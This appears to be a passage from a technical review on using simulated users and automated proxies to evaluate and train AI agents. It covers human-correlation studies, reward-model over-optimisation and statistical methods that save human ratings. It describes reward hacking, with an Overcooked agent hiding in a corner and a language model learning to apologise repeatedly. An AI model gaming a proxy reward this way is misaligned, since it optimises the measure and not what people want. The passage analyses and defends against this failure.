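The simulation was little better than chance at predicting individual preferences, picking the participant's own favourite 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' separate ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. The order of presentation also strongly influenced GPT-4o, which ranked the first model best in 44.9% of cases and the last model best in 7.2%. Because Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order each time, this bias cancelled out over the whole group but not for any one person. People and simulators both preferred longer conversations, which may explain some of their agreement about the models.

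Giving simulated users more detail about each person can bring their ratings closer to people's. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents. They averaged the ratings within groups, such as one assistant's conversations at one level of difficulty, and compared people's averages with those from simulated conversations. Adding profiles of individual users raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. The best profile for maths described only how the person interacted, while the best one for documents also included their preferences, knowledge and writing style.

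When the same AI judge rated the real conversations instead of simulated ones, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents. This suggests that simulating the user reduced accuracy only slightly in maths and rather more in documents.

A simulated maths conversation cost $0.09, compared with $5.33 for a human one. But the researchers extracted each profile from a real conversation with the person it describes, so someone had to pay for that conversation first. The profile could also reflect the assistant's behaviour, since a person who keeps asking for clarification may just have had a confusing tutor. This would make the correlations higher than they would be for a new assistant.

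Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers use simulators to compare many agents, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

### Whether people will trust an answer

Simulated users are worse at predicting how much people will rely on an AI. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) used an earlier study in which 50 people saw only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. The study covered five subjects and three degrees of certainty, so the simulated users had 15 reliance rates to reproduce.

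In a test that balanced the order of the two options, the closest model was Mistral Small, whose reliance rates differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average. People relied on 90.1% of confident answers about college maths, and the model relied on 43.2%. Its errors on the differences between subjects averaged 8.3 points. A repeat of the study with new people would be expected to miss these differences by about 3.5 points, and assuming no difference between subjects would miss by 4.6. In a separate test, Phi 3.5 mini came closer to people's reliance rates when the researchers told it to play a variety of people. Its average error was 20.0 points, but its errors on the differences between subjects averaged 17.2.

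Mistral Small put the 15 rates in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But most of that order is easy to guess from the wording, since you would expect "I'm certain" to persuade more people than "I'm not sure". Wang and Hu tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so a stronger model might do better. The advisers described earlier train on an assumed rule for when people accept advice. An adviser trained on a rule taken from Mistral Small would be prepared for readers far more sceptical of confident answers than these 50 people were.

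### Resembling users and training assistants

Four of the 31 simulators were specially trained to imitate users or human conversation, and they scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index. This seems to conflict with the writing-assistant experiment by Suh and colleagues, in which people preferred the assistant produced with the simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages. The conflict is sharper because Suh and colleagues built that simulator by following the recipe for one of the four, UserLM-8B, by Naous and colleagues.

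The difference in tasks probably explains much of it. A τ-bench customer has to follow a script with names, order numbers and fallback preferences. UserLM-8B used 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Agents succeeded less often with all four specialised models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following complex instructions. In the writing tasks, the simulator needed only a summary of what the user wanted, and no single wrong detail could make the conversation fail.

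Model size is a weaker explanation. UserLM-8B has eight billion parameters and the simulator in the writing experiment had 14 billion, but a seven-billion-parameter version of that simulator trained an assistant almost as good. The source of the human data may matter more. People chatting with a general assistant seldom complain about a late parcel, and Zhou and colleagues kept their own 495 conversations out of training to use them as a test. *ConvApparel* suggests that more relevant data could help. Its simulator learned from shopping conversations with good service, yet reacted realistically to poor service.

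A simulator can also be useful for training without closely resembling people. The half-trained cooks in Fictitious Co-Play were not built to resemble people, but training with them produced an agent that people worked well with. A simulated customer who gives the wrong order number spoils a test, because the agent fails through no fault of its own. In training, the same mistake could teach the agent to check the number, if the reward gives it credit for checking. A simulator's questionnaire answers make up a sixth of the index, but they don't matter for training if a separate judge supplies the reward, as in the writing experiment.

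A simulated user's resemblance to real people still matters when it changes what the assistant has to handle. In the writing experiment, simulators that used more real human messages generally trained better assistants. An index for choosing training partners might therefore give more weight to whether simulators withhold details and reply unexpectedly than to their use of dashes or their politeness.

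Researchers could test this by training a separate customer-service agent with each of several simulators and then having people use the agents. If the simulators with the highest index produced the best agents, developers could use the index to choose simulators for training. No such study appears to have been published by early December 2026.

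## How far a correlation with human judgement can be trusted in training

Researchers who report that a proxy correlates with human judgement may mean that it predicts human scores, that it ranks agents in the right order, or that training on it produces better partners. Developers most want the last to be true, but even a proxy that predicts scores and ranks agents perfectly can be useless for training.

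Suppose four Overcooked agents play with a cloned partner and then with people, and the proxy is how often each agent bumps into the clone:

| Agent | Collisions per game with the clone | Soups per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 10 |

The number of soups is exactly 12 minus the number of collisions, so the proxy predicts the scores and ranks the agents without error. A developer then trains a fifth agent to avoid collisions. It learns to stand in a corner, where it never bumps into anyone. The formula therefore predicts 12 soups, but the person has to cook alone and delivers 3. The original agents avoided collisions by anticipating their partner's moves, but standing in a corner was easier to learn.

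Something similar happened with programs that summarise news. ROUGE automatically scores how closely a text's wording matches a reference text. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) describes a research competition in which developers tuned their programs until the summaries scored as high on ROUGE as human-written ones, but people judged the programs' summaries hardly any better than before.

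### What choosing by proxy gains

Even without any training, a weak correlation wastes much of the benefit of a wide search. Suppose a developer has 100 agents, and across them the proxy and people's preference are jointly normal with correlation r. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, an agent at z on the proxy has an expected preference of r × z. The highest of 100 independent normal draws is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so

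expected preference for the agent with the best proxy score = 2.5 × r

This is 1.25 at r = 0.5 and only 0.5 at r = 0.2, which is roughly the range of the more useful Hanabi metrics. Screening more agents helps, but slowly:

| Agents screened | Choosing by true preference | By proxy, r = 0.5 | By proxy, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.65 |
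| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.77 |

A developer who measured people's preferences exactly for six agents would do as well (1.27) as one who screened 100 agents using a proxy with r = 0.5. Screening 10,000 agents using a proxy with r = 0.2 is worse than measuring people's preferences exactly for three (0.85).

The rest of the winner's lead on the proxy is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a proxy that equals the true value X plus independent normal noise Z, where both average zero:

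expected X = proxy × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If X has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 3, the proxy has a standard deviation of 2 and its correlation with X, r, is 0.5. An agent whose proxy score is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean is 5 points above it, and on average only a quarter of that, 1.25 points, comes from X.

### When more optimisation does harm

In this model a harder search always helps at least a little. Real training can do worse, for two reasons.

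Training can push a model's outputs outside the range in which the correlation was measured. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that learns from data in which longer answers are always better. Beyond some length this stops being true, but the proxy keeps rewarding length. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of rational agents, compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that such failures are hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

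Training can also remove what caused the correlation. If informative answers tend to be long, length will correlate with quality, but a model rewarded for length can add padding instead of information. Similarly, the agent in the corner of the kitchen avoided collisions without becoming a better partner.

How far a proxy can be trusted also depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors only make optimisation less efficient. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options. A *reward model* is a network trained to predict which of two replies people prefer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), such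 a model can be accurate on average and still fail, because optimisation selects for the replies that the model overrates most.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model being trained on those scores learned to apologise repeatedly, and training collapsed.

A simplified version shows how this can happen despite a high correlation. Suppose a proxy measures the quality of replies perfectly, with one exception. It gives a score of 10 to any reply with an apology, and one reply in 1,000 has one, regardless of its quality. Quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between proxy and quality is 0.95. A program writes n replies and keeps the one that scores highest:

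| Replies written | Chance of at least one apology | Average proxy score of the chosen reply | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.22 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.51 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

Choosing from 100 replies works well, but choosing from 10,000 is no better than taking a reply at random, even though the proxy score is at its highest. Checking the proxy beforehand would probably not have revealed the flaw, because a random sample of 300 replies has a 74% chance of containing no apology.

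### Over-optimisation of learned rewards

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this pattern carefully in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the large reward model scored the results. They optimised by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n*, which means generating n replies and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

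They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 when n is 100. The true score followed

best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 replies, then tested it on up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the loss in true score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model was barely better than guessing.

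Overoptimization also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of human data can support. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence from the original model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

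√ min(K, log M)

Once K is larger than about log M, further optimisation doesn't help and may do harm. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied comparisons in place of people, and the proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of them. For the smallest proxies, a linear fit in √log M explained 99% of the variation in the best true score they reached. A linear fit in log M did almost as well, but one in √M explained only 80%. More data therefore helps very slowly, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million increases √log M by only 41%.

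The formula closely resembles the arithmetic of choosing among 100 agents because the best of n normal draws lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimising a learned reward behaves much like using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many such draws.

In both sets of experiments, a model rather than people supplied the scores treated as true. Gao and colleagues point out that the experiments therefore leave out a further gap between the labels people give and what they really want. Automated scores can differ widely from real people's preferences. In one case of training with simulated users, scores from AI judges rose by 20 points without a clear gain in people's preferences.

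### Limiting the damage

A common remedy is to penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, as in the training of the Hanabi proxies. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty only had the effect of stopping training early. The model drifted less, but at any given distance from its starting point, its true score was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. The penalty helped more in Hanabi, probably because the starting point was a model trained to imitate human players, which contained information about people that the game score lacked.

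Stopping training early works if the developer knows when to stop. The proxy cannot show this, because it usually keeps rising after the true score has peaked, so developers need to save versions of the agent during training and have people try several of them.

Using several proxies helps when they make different mistakes. In the earlier example with a noise variance of 3, averaging three proxies with independent noise raises r from 0.5 to 0.71, and the expected preference for the best of 100 agents from 1.25 to 1.77. Taking the lowest of several scores gives better protection against rare flaws. If three proxies each overrate one reply in 1,000, independently of one another, all three overrate the same reply only once in a billion. But proxies that learned from the same data tend to share flaws. The Hanabi metrics overlapped so much that Siu and colleagues could not get a stable result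 from fitting all the metrics together, which is a further difficulty for their proposed blend.

Retraining the proxy on fresh human data deals with the problem more directly, because people then judge the kind of behaviour that training has produced. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting a distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same, the true score becomes

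k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

Four rounds instead of one would add β × d × log 4, or about 1.4βd. α already includes the loss from ordinary noise, and retraining doesn't recover it.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues for combining remedies, because limiting drift doesn't make a bad reward reliable, and a better-shaped reward, such as a capped one, still fails under strong enough optimisation.

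### Testing with fewer people

A proxy that is too weak to train on can still make human tests cheaper. *Prediction-powered inference* is a family of statistical methods that combine a small number of human measurements with many automatic ones. Without these methods, a researcher would have to choose, in an example from *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), between 100 human labels, which are unbiased but imprecise, and 5,000 automatic ones, which are precise but possibly biased.

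Suppose a developer wants to know an agent's average score with people. Let Y be the human score on one trial and F the proxy's value for the same trial. The developer has both for n trials, and the proxy alone for N more of the same kind. The combined estimate is

mean of Y + λ × (mean of F in the N extra trials − mean of F in the n human trials)

The part in brackets corrects for chance differences in which tasks people were given. If they happened to get easy tasks, the proxy will be higher than usual on those tasks, and the formula lowers the human average accordingly. A proxy that is always two points too high doesn't affect the result, because the two points cancel.

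If N is very large, the average of F in the extra trials is almost exact, and the variance of the estimate is

[ Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, F) + λ² Var(F) ] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, F) / Var(F). Substituting that value, and using r² = Cov(Y, F)² / (Var(Y) Var(F)), gives

Var(Y) × (1 − r²) / n

A test with m human trials and no proxy has a variance of Var(Y)/m. The two are equally precise when

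n = (1 − r²) × m

The proxy therefore saves 4% of the human trials at r = 0.2, 25% at r = 0.5 and 81% at r = 0.9. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive the same rule and show that when proxy data are limited, the saving falls from r² to r² × N/(n + N).

An automated metric can reduce the number of people needed to rate an agent only if it correlates with human scores across individual trials with that agent. The Hanabi metrics cannot do this because they have one value per agent, which cannot account for differences between games with the same agent. A simulated customer can, if the developer runs it on the same tasks as people and it tends to succeed and fail on the same ones as they do.

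Correlations with human judgement are often much lower across trials than across systems. Chaganty and colleagues found that ROUGE scores correlated well with human judgements of which question-answering systems were better, but the correlation was only 0.31 for individual answers from one system. Across their tests, combining automatic and human scores saved just 7% to 13% of the cost. Disagreement between people also limits the saving. If half the variation in ratings comes from people judging the same answer differently, even a proxy that perfectly predicted each answer's average rating could save only half the ratings.

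When two agents are compared, Y is the difference between their human scores on the same task and F is the difference between their proxy scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested this on machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. When they relied on an AI judge alone, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding human scores brought this close to 95%, with narrower intervals than human scores alone. Testing both systems on the same texts was more precise in nearly every comparison. They warn that the usual test can give too many false positives in small samples, where they recommend a permutation test instead.

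A simpler method gets most of the benefit. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted items into ten bands by proxy score and had people judge a random sample from each band, in proportion to its size. After that, even the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. The bands and the correction use the same information, so a developer should not add their benefits together.

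More precise scores don't always give a better ranking. When Liu and colleagues used the proxy to send more human judgements to the bands that looked most uncertain, the score estimates improved for 13 of 19 systems, but the chance of identifying the best system fell from 99.1% to 97.2%.

### A testing plan for a new AI teammate

Suppose a company has 40 versions of a new customer-service agent and 1,000 test tasks. It first runs every version on every task with a simulated customer that none of them trained with. The 40,000 conversations cost $3,600 at $0.09 each, the price Dou and colleagues reported for simulated maths tutoring. The same number of conversations with people, at $5.33 each, would cost about $213,000.

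The company keeps six versions for people to test: the four with the highest simulated scores, one from the middle and one from near the bottom. The last two help show whether the simulated scores separate good versions from bad ones and whether they are too low for a version that people like.

Next comes the human sample. Different people try the same tasks with different versions, without knowing which version they have, and rate each conversation from 1 to 10. The company decides in advance that its main comparison is between the top two versions, and that a difference of half a point would matter. If the difference in ratings on a task has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting half a point at the usual 5% level requires

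7.85 × 2.5² / 0.5² ≈ 197 tasks

A pilot with 50 of the tasks gives a correlation of 0.5 between the human and simulated differences. Because the company has only 1,000 tasks in all, this reduces the number it needs by about 21% instead of 25%, to about 155. For six versions, that means 930 human conversations instead of 1,182, which saves about $1,340. But 50 tasks give only a rough estimate. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.68, so the reduction could be as small as 5% (about 186 tasks) or as large as 41% (about 116). A cautious company would plan for a reduction near the low end of that range.

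The company then compares the simulator's ranking of the six versions with people's. A random ranking would agree with people on at least 13 of the 15 pairs only 2.8% of the time, so a result that good is reasonable evidence that the simulator can rank versions like these. With four versions, even a perfect match would happen by chance 4.2% of the time. The company should also repeat the check for different groups of customers, since simulators can be less accurate for some dialects than for others. If the rankings disagree, the company should choose by the human ratings and stop using the simulator to screen new versions.

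If they agree, the company may train the best version further, with the simulator's ratings as the reward. It adds a penalty for drift and saves a copy of the agent at regular intervals. The earlier correlation of 0.5 was measured on agents that had not trained on this reward, so it doesn't show how people will rate the new one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises testing the final system with fresh human judgements and with prompts designed to make it fail.

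New participants therefore compare the trained agent, and a few of the saved copies, with the version from before training. The company can use the simulator to correct these results too, as long as it recalculates λ from the new trials. If the agent has learned to exploit the simulator, the new correlation may be close to zero. The correction would then not reduce the number of tasks needed, so the company should budget for all 197 this time. If the simulated ratings have risen but the human ones have not, the company should go back to the copy that people rated highest and retrain the simulator on the new human conversations before training the agent again.
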